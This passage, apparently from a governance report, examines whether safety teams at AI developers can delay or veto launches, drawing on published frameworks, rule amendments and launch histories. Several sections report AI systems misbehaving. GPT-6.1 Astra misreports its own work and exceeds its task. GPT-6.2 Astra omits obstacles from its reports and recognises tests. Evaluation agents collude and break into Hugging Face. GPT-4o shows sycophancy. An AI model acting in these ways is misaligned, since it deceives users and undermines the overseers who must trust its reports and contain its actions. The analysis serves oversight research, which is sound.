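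| Who amends the rules? | Management, after the group's recommendation | The board, "in consultation with" the Trust |
| Internal use? | Partly covered | Partly covered, sometimes only after use begins |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises on launches, but it decides which doubtful cases need review. It also approves the threat models, which describe how a severe harm could come about and form the basis for OpenAI's danger thresholds. The group can therefore influence which capabilities the company treats as dangerous long before anyone proposes a launch.

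Management's control over the group's membership weakens that influence. Members serve for one year, and management decides whether to reappoint them. Management also chooses the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. A chief executive who dislikes the group's advice can therefore replace its members within a year without breaking a rule. At E*Trade Bank, by contrast, the chief executive needed the approval of the board's risk committee to remove the risk officer.

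OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. But neither framework requires the chief executive to explain an override in writing or report it to the board. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand this information, though its members may first have to learn that there was a disagreement.

The committee's own power is harder to code because OpenAI's documents and public statements differ. The Preparedness Framework gives only the full board the power to reverse a decision. However, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* (2024) that the committee itself can delay launches. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware also allowed the committee to halt a release. The committee is therefore best coded as having a power to delay,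 even though the Preparedness Framework does not give it one. It has to act to delay a launch, because launches can go ahead without its approval.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer seems to have a stronger formal position than anyone in OpenAI's advisory group. The officer's duties include "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions", and the officer and the chief executive make the final determination together. This most naturally means that a launch needs approval from both, which would give the officer a veto. But Anthropic does not state what happens if they disagree, so a chief executive could argue that the more senior of the two decides.

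The officer's independence is also unclear. The policy does not specify who appoints, pays or removes the officer. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the job from another co-founder, the chief technology officer. A co-founder is probably harder to ignore or dismiss than a risk manager hired for the job, but also has a large stake in the company and other work that depends on releasing good models. The bank studies provide little guidance on this, because the risk officers in them did not usually own a large part of the bank.

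Anthropic also schedules approvals separately from launches. The chief executive and the officer approve a risk report covering the company's models every three to six months, rather than one for each release. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model. The board and the Trust receive the risk report and the decisions based on it after the two executives have approved the report. Outside reviewers, when Anthropic uses them, receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment. A board that disagreed might therefore have to reverse a decision, and Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that it would be less willing to do that than to refuse beforehand.

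### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three developers published frameworks in 2025 that assign decisions in different ways. They may have replaced these editions since, so the comparison with OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 rules is loose.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had the clearest stop rule. Once a model reached a critical capability level, the company would release it only after an internal governance body found the safety case adequate. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) This gave the body a veto on paper, but the rule identified it only as the "appropriate" body. If it were made up of senior product executives, the safety function would not hold the veto.

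Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 let a leadership team decide whether to approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. The team could stop a launch, but it was part of management. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 provided for "risk owners", who would be responsible for reducing particular risks. Having risk owners answers one of McKee's questions, about who is accountable, but being responsible for a risk does not by itself give someone the right to stop a launch.

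### Internal use and training

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers some of the period before public release, when only staff use a model. It requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before large-scale internal use of a model with "High" cybersecurity abilities. At the higher "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development, and development must halt until the company has specified them. The Frontier Governance Framework extends to internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight.

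Anthropic's risk reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research than models it has already analysed. But the company has 30 days after identifying such a model to publish an analysis, and its staff may be using the model in the meantime. The next risk report must discuss how Anthropic made the decision to deploy the model and whether it still looks reasonable. Having to explain the decision may encourage caution, but it does not delay deployment.

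OpenAI has recently written stricter rules for training than for launches, which can go ahead even when the advisory group has doubts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitoring that alerts the safety, security and research teams when a model appears to cross a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

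In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out initial guidelines for the documents that staff should write before continuing a large training run. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the senior leaders who review these documents include the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head of research, and each can veto the run. Another team member must also look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, and the training team must reply to it.

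On paper, this gives the head of safety a veto over training runs, but not over launches. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and working on a framework to codify them, so a coder should record the veto as provisional. The dissenting report resembles the adversarial review in Berg's mortgage study, where the risk managers' pay did not depend on lending. The report's value may depend on whether its writer's bonus and promotion are tied to the training run.

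### Rules that depend on competitors

Some commitments become weaker when a rival takes more risk. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this and conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

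Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already done so, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". This slightly overstates the contrast, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. According to Fortune, the new framework divided AI safety and security experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

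The clause weakens the safety function's authority. A safety team that objects to weak safeguards can normally point to the company's own standard, but once management decides that a rival has changed the situation, it can lower that standard, and the advisory group cannot stop it. Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also objects that OpenAI's rules on safeguards do not specify how confident the company must be that they work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If so, OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards without invoking the clause or publicly acknowledging the change.

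Anthropic also allows the argument that competitors' models already create most of the risk, but if it plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. The Trust, which Anthropic would otherwise just inform, then has a veto. The policy does not specify who judges whether the argument plays a major role, and the executives who write the report have some freedom to present it as minor.

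### Amendment as a form of authority

A veto can be removed by changing the rule that creates it, as Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's argument about delegated authority implies. The coding procedure therefore treats the power to amend that rule as part of the right to decide.

At OpenAI, management also decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework. The people who may propose updates to the Frontier Governance Framework include the advisory group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, and the general counsel. The legal department oversees the process. The board's safety committee sees material changes "for oversight", which is weaker than approval, and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days of the update. Outsiders could therefore learn that a rule had been weakened only after the company had used the new version.

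Anthropic's arrangement is firmer because the chief executive cannot formally change the policy alone. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, which the board must approve after consulting the Trust. The Trust can block a change only indirectly, through its power to elect directors. The company publishes the new text no later than the day it takes effect.

A coder should record the direction and timing of each amendment as well as who approved it. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of versions, which makes this possible:

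| Date | Change | Effect on constraints |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Longest interval between full risk assessments rises from three months to six | Looser |
| May 2025 | A security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Version 3 replaces the commitment to stop without adequate safeguards | Mostly looser, with more disclosure |
| April 2026 | The Trust gains powers to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
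| July 2026 | At least 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff, must receive unredacted risk reports; Anthropic must disclose redactions in public versions | Mixed |

The October 2024 change followed a small breach, in which Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The company said a longer interval would prevent rushed work, which is plausible, and it disclosed the breach itself. The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic first applied the security standard, to Claude Opus 4. The company said the threats in question did not depend much on theft by the few employees capable of it. The record does not show that management overrode its safety staff in either case, and the staff may have proposed the changes themselves. But a rule relaxed shortly before it would apply deserves a closer look than one changed when it isn't about to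 apply.

A developer can also amend its rules out of care, because old rules may miss new dangers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, when many of the concerns were still theoretical. OpenAI began rewriting it after its agents broke into another company's systems. The number of amendments is therefore a poor indicator of the safety function's authority. A more useful indicator is whether the safety function can block a change that would weaken its own position, and neither company's published rules clearly give it that right.

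### Anthropic's third version

The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the most important amendment so far, because it changed what happens when safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. If a model needed a higher level of protection that the company could not put in place at once, the earlier policy allowed it to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels by other means. But the commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

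Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". It promises to delay development in two situations, both involving highly capable models. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead, and that promise lapses once it no longer believes the lead is significant. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such models, or is about to, has strong safety measures. Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so.

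The company's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also presented the new version as a way to make decisions more transparent and accountable.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the rewrite at Anthropic, described pressure under the old policy to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. If finding that a model had such capabilities could force the company to stop, everyone involved had a reason to hope for a different result. Similarly, the consumer loan study found that loan officers changed the data on applications that had just missed the cut-off. Anthropic's record is consistent with Karnofsky's account. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company determined that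 Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out had become harder and relied on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Neither Karnofsky's account nor this determination shows that anyone reached a false conclusion.

Critics objected to the loss of fixed thresholds. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had read a draft and told *TIME* that without them, danger could increase gradually with no single moment that raised the alarm. The competitor clauses are open to another objection, because Anthropic's promise to delay applies only while it leads. It would not apply in a close race, when commercial pressure is strongest and a safety team most needs a rule to point to.

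Both sides may be right about authority. A strict threshold gives safety staff leverage over a reluctant executive, but only if they can report honestly that a model has crossed it. Under version 3, they can report a danger without automatically stopping the company, but they then have to persuade the chief executive that the danger outweighs the benefits of going ahead. Karnofsky's argument would gain support if Anthropic now acknowledged dangerous capabilities more readily in its risk reports than it did in its earlier assessments. If the company acknowledged serious risks in those reports and kept launching models on the same terms, that would support the critics.

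### Three lines of defence and internal audit

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes that developers adopt a structure used in banking and other industries. It divides responsibility among three groups. The first line is the research and product teams, which manage the risks of what they build. The second is specialists who advise and challenge those teams, and it would include most of what a developer calls its safety function. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two lines work and reports to the board instead of management.

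The structure could close gaps between teams by giving each risk an owner, a challenger and a checker. It also shows where the present rules combine roles. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves launches, oversees compliance with the policy and receives reports of violations. The company limits this conflict by letting staff report to another executive, or to a board member if the complaint concerns the officer. It also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer examines whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

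In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argues for the third line. Auditors could find safety practices that do not work, give directors information about risks that management has not filtered, and receive complaints from whistleblowers. For example, an auditor could check the last 20 launches to see whether the safety report was complete before the decision, whether product teams met the conditions of approval, and how often management went against the advice. This would give the board a record of overrides, which the published rules do not require. Professional standards also call for the board to approve the chief auditor's appointment, pay and removal. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes such protections for its head of safety.

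The evidence for these proposals is indirect. Schuett argues mainly from accepted practice in other industries, and he warns that internal audit slows work down, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practice. Some support comes from the accounting researcher Matthew Ege, who found in 2015 that management misconduct was less likely at US companies with better internal audit functions. But good management may explain both the better auditing and the lower misconduct, and misconduct such as false accounting is easier to define than a poor judgement about a new model.

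Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the three lines of defence had given banks a misplaced sense of security. It found that responsibilities had become blurred and that staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge colleagues who brought in revenue. An AI developer could likewise create all three lines and still leave the product team in charge. Internal audit is therefore easier to justify as a way to inform the board than as a way to give the safety function power.

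### How much the rules reveal

Omissions from a developer's rules can be informative. A developer that wants the public to trust its safety function has reason to publish any veto the function holds, which takes only a few lines. If the rules let management proceed without the function's sign-off, or don't address the question, the function probably either has no veto or has one that management wants to remain free to ignore. Omitting pay and dismissal is weaker evidence, because those terms usually appear in private contracts, and omitting the board is weaker still where company law supplies the missing rules.

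A rule establishes formal authority but is little evidence of real authority. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework names the Head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The clause on proposing changes stayed the same throughout the dispute, whatever had happened to the team. Anthropic's clause on the Responsible Scaling Officer would likewise read the same whether the officer had refused several launches that the chief executive wanted or had approved every one.

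## Reading the record of launches, holds and overrides

A developer's launch history can show whether anyone has used the rights its rules grant, and what happened when they tried. The history is recorded in a launch log, a table with one row for every proposed launch, including those that never took place. News reports are a poor substitute because reporters mostly hear about unusual decisions, which cannot show how often management followed the safety function's advice.

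### Building a launch log

| Entry | What to record | When to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The release date, customers and safeguards that the product team proposes | Before the safety function gives its advice |
| Cost of waiting | The revenue and customers that the company expects to lose through a delay | Before the decision |
| Advice | What the safety function recommends, how strongly, and any dissent | Before the decision |
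| Decision | What the company chose and who made the choice | The same day |
| Changes | How the release differed from the plan | At release |
| Incidents | Harm, repairs and withdrawals | For at least a year after release |

The timing prevents people from changing their accounts afterward. A product team that lost an argument may later claim it never planned to launch in October, and safety staff may remember a mild doubt as a firm warning once a model has caused harm.

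The most useful comparison is between the safety function's advice and management's decision. When the safety function objected to a launch, management either held the launch or overrode the objection. The log should also show launches that management delayed without an objection from the safety function. If there are many of these, the executives are cautious on their own, and their other holds are weaker evidence of the safety function's authority.

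SecureBio, an outside tester that assesses biological risks, published something close to a log entry in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). According to the report, SecureBio received OpenAI's model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With the surrounding filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

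Given these dates, the testers' finding probably led OpenAI to change a safeguard, although its staff may already have been working on that change. The change was modest, because versions with the full set of safeguards had refused the requests all along. The four days between the final report and the release left little time to deal with any new problem.

### Why costly holds are more informative

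Executives have their own reasons to avoid a disastrous launch. Let *C* be the cost of waiting and *L* the company's loss if the launch goes wrong. Let *q* be the probability that management would assign to that loss without the safety function's advice, and *V* the value to the company of appearing careful. Management would then delay the launch unprompted if

*q* × *L* + *V* > *C*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failed launch would cost the company $2 billion, that management puts the chance of failure at 1%, and that a reputation for care is worth $5 million. Management would then accept a delay costing up to $25 million out of self-interest alone. Self-interest could therefore explain a $10 million hold, but a $200 million hold would need a safety function to explain it, unless the executives privately saw a much greater danger.

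Overrides, by contrast, are more informative when the delay would have cost less. Management may respect its safety staff and still refuse a delay that would cost $200 million, but if it refuses one that would cost $10 million, it evidently gives their objections little weight.

Outsiders can only roughly estimate the cost of a delay. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported OpenAI's second-quarter 2026 revenue as $6.7 billion (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). That is about $515 million a week, most of which would arrive with or without a new model. If a new model raised revenue by 5%, an invented figure, each week of delay would cost about $26 million. The real cost could be much higher if customers moved to a competitor in the meantime.

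OpenAI's delay of an open-weight model in July 2025 probably cost it little revenue, because anyone can run such a model without paying its developer. Chief executive Sam Altman announced the delay about a week before the planned launch, and it was the model's second postponement, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. Altman wanted more safety tests and, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), stressed that the company could not recall published weights. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, roughly three weeks late. Management had good reason to be careful anyway, because the release was irreversible.

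Anthropic made a more expensive choice in 2022. By its own account, it trained the first version of Claude that spring and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November and took the lead in the consumer market. The hold is strong evidence that Anthropic would give up revenue for safety. But the founders who ran the company shared the concern, so the hold, like Amodei's pause in 2026, is weak evidence about a safety team's authority.

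### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was to succeed GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had delayed. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement.

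OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. It dropped the plan after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in *The Wall Street Journal* on 28 September. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview that it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go beyond its task without asking, sometimes by using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

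Jain told the press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". That bar is not public, so outsiders cannot check how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI set the bar before seeing the results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, but not for how honestly a model reports on its work.

The public record is also unclear about who decided. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press report, attributes the explanation to Jain and the decision to OpenAI, without naming the person who made it. Under the company's written rules, the decision belonged to the chief executive or a designee. Jain may have recommended the cancellation, ordered it as a designee, or only explained a decision others had made.

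The safety function appears to have had real authority in the counterfactual sense, at least as a source of information, because OpenAI would probably have launched the model without the test results. The launch was only days or weeks away, the model had commercial advantages over the one on sale, and the stated reasons for not launching it were specific test results.

There is much less evidence that OpenAI's safety function could have stopped a launch that management still wanted. Altman had publicly called for the industry to slow down, and nothing in the reports by Zeff and Beaumont suggests that an executive argued for release after seeing the results. OpenAI also had relatively little to lose by waiting. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and that OpenAI had launched two further GPT-6 models the week before. The company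 expected its next models to be even more capable.

Another explanation is that the model was cancelled simply because it was a defective product. Customers who pay for an AI agent do not want one that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions, so a product manager with no interest in safety might have cancelled it too. Readers could test this explanation if the log included the product team's recommendation. The explanation would fail if the product team wanted to launch with a warning to customers and Jain's team refused.

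Legal exposure is also a plausible motive. Three days before the news, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites. Releasing a model that its own tests had found worse at staying within its task would have been hard to defend in court. The danger of a lawsuit was real, since the *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Legal caution may explain why management listened, but the safety team still mattered because OpenAI's lawyers would have needed its results to see the risk.

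A desire for publicity explains the announcement better than it explains the cancellation. The news came a day before Altman's speech at OpenAI's developer conference and a White House meeting of AI executives, when an example of restraint was useful to the company. Ray notes that OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the *Journal* had reported it, although Jain's interview shows that the company cooperated with the story. OpenAI could have earned some of the same credit by promising more tests, without giving up a product.

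The release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November makes the episode harder to interpret, because it came only two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October debut. According to OpenAI's test summary, reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new model was roughly level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

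That weakness resembles one of the two that led OpenAI to reject GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may have had a much milder form of it, or OpenAI may have relaxed its standard between September and November. To tell which, outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests and the standard in force on each date. Even matching scores would leave some doubt, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that unchanged scores may therefore hide a decline.

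A log should also identify models by how they were trained, not only by name. Otherwise, if a developer cancelled one release and sold much of the same model under another name, the log would record a hold. On 26 October, between the cancellation and the November launch, OpenAI published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, which shares the cancelled model's version number. That alone does not establish that the two models are related.

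### An update that OpenAI released despite testers' doubts

If the product-defect explanation is right, a developer will fix faults that annoy customers and neglect dangers that customers enjoy. OpenAI faced a danger of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

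OpenAI described its decision to release the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). Its standard evaluations looked good, and the users in a trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they had not named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company released the update on the basis of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

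*The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that the objections inside the company had been more definite. Employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the update validated users too readily and discussed its sycophancy before the launch. Users in the trial were also more likely to return to ChatGPT each day, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to proceed.

This was an override only in a loose sense, because neither the testers nor the tone team had a veto, and neither was the body that reviews severe risks. The case is still informative because the company did not delay the update despite the doubts of experienced staff. The update was one of several to a model already on sale, and waiting two weeks would hardly have affected the company's position.

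Afterwards OpenAI changed its launch rules, promising to treat faults such as deception and unreliable behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the trial results were good. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise, but the decision was easier because the model had done badly on tests. A harder case would be a model that scores well and pleases its users but worries the people who examined it.

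| OpenAI launch | Concern | Outcome | Who explained it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers' unease about its behaviour | Released, then withdrawn | The company | None |
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | Unfinished tests on a model that OpenAI could not recall | Delayed | Altman | About three weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Possible "Critical" hacking abilities | Released with stronger safeguards | The company | 27 days from the announcement |
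| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and exceeding its task | Cancelled | Jain | Two and a half to seven weeks until GPT-6.2 Astra |

The table does not include the safety function's advice because, for most of these launches, the public knows the company's reasons but not who recommended what.

### Holds and overrides at other developers

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) contains an unusually clear objection, though it came from outside the company. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version and advised Anthropic not to release it, even internally. Anthropic released a later version after making training changes that it believed had largely solved the problem. Whether Anthropic followed the advice depends on what Apollo would have concluded about the later version. A log should therefore record the exact model version that the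 advice was about.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive security work, because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Google's later restriction of Gemini 4 Argon was a similar hold. It is difficult to estimate how much money a developer gives up by restricting a release, because it can still charge the customers it admits and may lack the computing power to serve everyone anyway. A log would need to record how many customers asked for access and whether the developer could have supplied them.

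A developer can also avoid a launch review, or delay publishing it, by labelling a release as something less than a full launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation weeks later, explaining that the release had been "experimental". Outsiders should record a launch on the day the public can first use the model, whatever the developer calls it.

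The best evidence of an override at Meta comes from internal documents that New Mexico filed in a lawsuit, which Reuters reported on in January 2026. The state says chief executive Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to chatbot companions after safety staff had warned that the chatbots could engage in sexual conversations. Meta accused the state of selecting documents to give a misleading picture. If the state's account is accurate, Meta's safety staff could not stop a launch they had warned management about.

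CNN reported in January 2026 that Elon Musk had long resisted restrictions on xAI's chatbot Grok, including its image generator. By then, users had used it to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real people. xAI tightened the restrictions that month, as regulators in several countries opened investigations or blocked the service. Outside pressure explains the change at least as well as any influence of the safety staff, though a log would list it as a change on safety grounds.

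### Decisions about training, testing and internal use

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody had proposed a launch, so even a safety committee with full power to veto launches could not have used that power to prevent the attack.

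One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. Another, which OpenAI had neither released nor publicly named, also played a key role, and the company later deactivated it, according to Fortune (2026). A log that covered only proposed launches might omit a decision as drastic as deactivating a model.

Staff can stop dangerous work only if they know about it. In its August account, OpenAI acknowledged that it had mainly monitored internal use of frontier models and the training runs it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. Safety staff might have had the authority to stop an unmonitored run but received no warning that they should.

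After the attack, OpenAI paused work in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. The company described "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring needed about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. By the cost criterion, the pause is strong evidence that safety concerns mattered, but after such a public failure management had powerful reasons of its own to stop.

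The developer may also have wanted to keep its researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of them would have left if there had been no pause. If so, safety staff had influence through the threat of resignation, whatever their formal rights.

A second pause followed in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed incidents from the summer. If safety staff had known about the incidents for weeks while training continued, the disclosure probably caused the pause, but if they had only just discovered them, the company acted quickly. A log should include the date someone first raised the alarm, to show which of these happened.

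The decision to restart after a pause may reveal more about a safety function's authority than the pause itself. After a scandal, almost everyone agrees to a pause, but disagreement returns as the delay grows and competitors move ahead. OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". A useful entry would name the people who had to be confident, list the safeguards they required, and record whether any of them objected when training resumed.

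OpenAI has since added a check before internal use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which a model must presumably pass before staff can use it. Formally, this is a veto over internal use, unless somebody can waive it. Staff could face considerable pressure to do so, since a stronger model can speed up the company's own research. Waiting would then mean losing research time, which doesn't appear in sales figures.

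Anthropic reached a different conclusion after its own models gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests in which they had internet access by mistake. In August it maintained that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. This does not show that its safety function was weaker than OpenAI's. Anthropic's incidents were less serious because its models had not broken out of a closed environment, and its safety staff may have agreed with the decision. To judge their authority, an outsider would need to know whether any of them had recommended a pause.

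### Which decisions become public

Companies decide which holds to announce, and they rarely announce overrides. Suppose a safety function objects to eight launches in two years, and management holds two of the launches and overrides the other six objections. If each hold has a 90% chance of being announced and each override has a 10% chance of leaking, the public will learn of 1.8 holds and 0.6 overrides on average. Management will seem to have accepted 75% of the objections (1.8 ÷ 2.4), when it accepted 25%.

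Researchers have measured this kind of distortion in medicine. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the medical journals with all 74 trials that drug companies had registered with the US regulator. The regulator considered 38 trials positive, and the companies published 37 of them. Of the other 36, only three appeared in print as clearly not positive. In the journals, 94% of the trials seemed to have succeeded, but the regulator considered only 51% positive. The researchers could discover this only because companies had to register the trials before anyone knew the results.

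Silence about a launch is hard to interpret. If everyone knew that a company had a record of holds, its refusal to publish would suggest that the record was poor. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 why this inference fails when outsiders are unsure whether the company has anything to disclose. A developer that announces no holds may have overridden its safety staff or received no objections from them.

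Some companies also have reasons to conceal holds. Announcing one can reveal an unreleased product, alarm investors or let competitors know they have time to catch up. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, which could make them more eager to appear careful but also more reluctant to admit that a product had failed. Outsiders may therefore hear about only some of the holds, and those may not be representative.

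Outsiders also can't easily tell a safety delay from an ordinary one. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth, its largest model at the time, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Nobody called that a safety hold, but a company in the same position could. In the Yicai article, 刘 describes internet users who suspected that safety might become a standard excuse for disappointing training runs. They offered no evidence that OpenAI had done this, but test results from before the pause would be the obvious way to rule it out.

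Overrides can take years to become public. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account from March 2025, Altman told OpenAI's board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. The director Helen Toner asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one. The public learned of this more than two years later, after a dispute between Altman and OpenAI's board had led many people to talk to reporters. Leaks depend on circumstances like these, and they usually come from people who lost the argument. A developer with few leaks may have few overrides, or it may have loyal staff and strict confidentiality agreements.

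Outsiders can reduce the bias by starting from a complete list of released models instead of from news about holds. For each release, they can search system cards, testers' reports, court filings and the press for an objection. Where they find nothing, they should enter "unknown" rather than "no objection". For most developers, most rows will be nearly empty, which accurately reflects how little the public knows.

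The list will still omit products that a company cancelled in secret. Only the developer can fill that gap, and it could do so without revealing its plans by publishing each year how many launches its teams proposed, how many the safety function opposed, and how many of those opposed went ahead unchanged. It could also give an outside party each planned release date in advance, as drug companies register their trials, and allow the dates to be published a year later.

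## Measuring the safety team's resources, access and staff turnover

Serious disagreements over launches are rare and mostly secret, so a launch log can take years to become informative. But a developer allocates computing power, staff and testing time continually, and anyone with the figures can track them each quarter. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a safety team without the means to investigate loses real authority even if its formal rights stay the same. Ample resources are much weaker evidence that a team has authority, because management can fund it generously and still ignore its conclusions.

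### Computing power promised and delivered

Safety researchers need computing power to test models and to experiment with safer ones. They compete for it with the teams that build new models and serve customers, so their allocation reflects management's priorities. The basic measure, calculated each quarter, is

safety share = GPU-hours used for safety work ÷ GPU-hours used for all research and development

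A GPU-hour is an hour of work by one of the chips used to train and run AI models. If the developer has promised the team a certain number of GPU-hours, outsiders should also divide the number the team has received by the number due so far.

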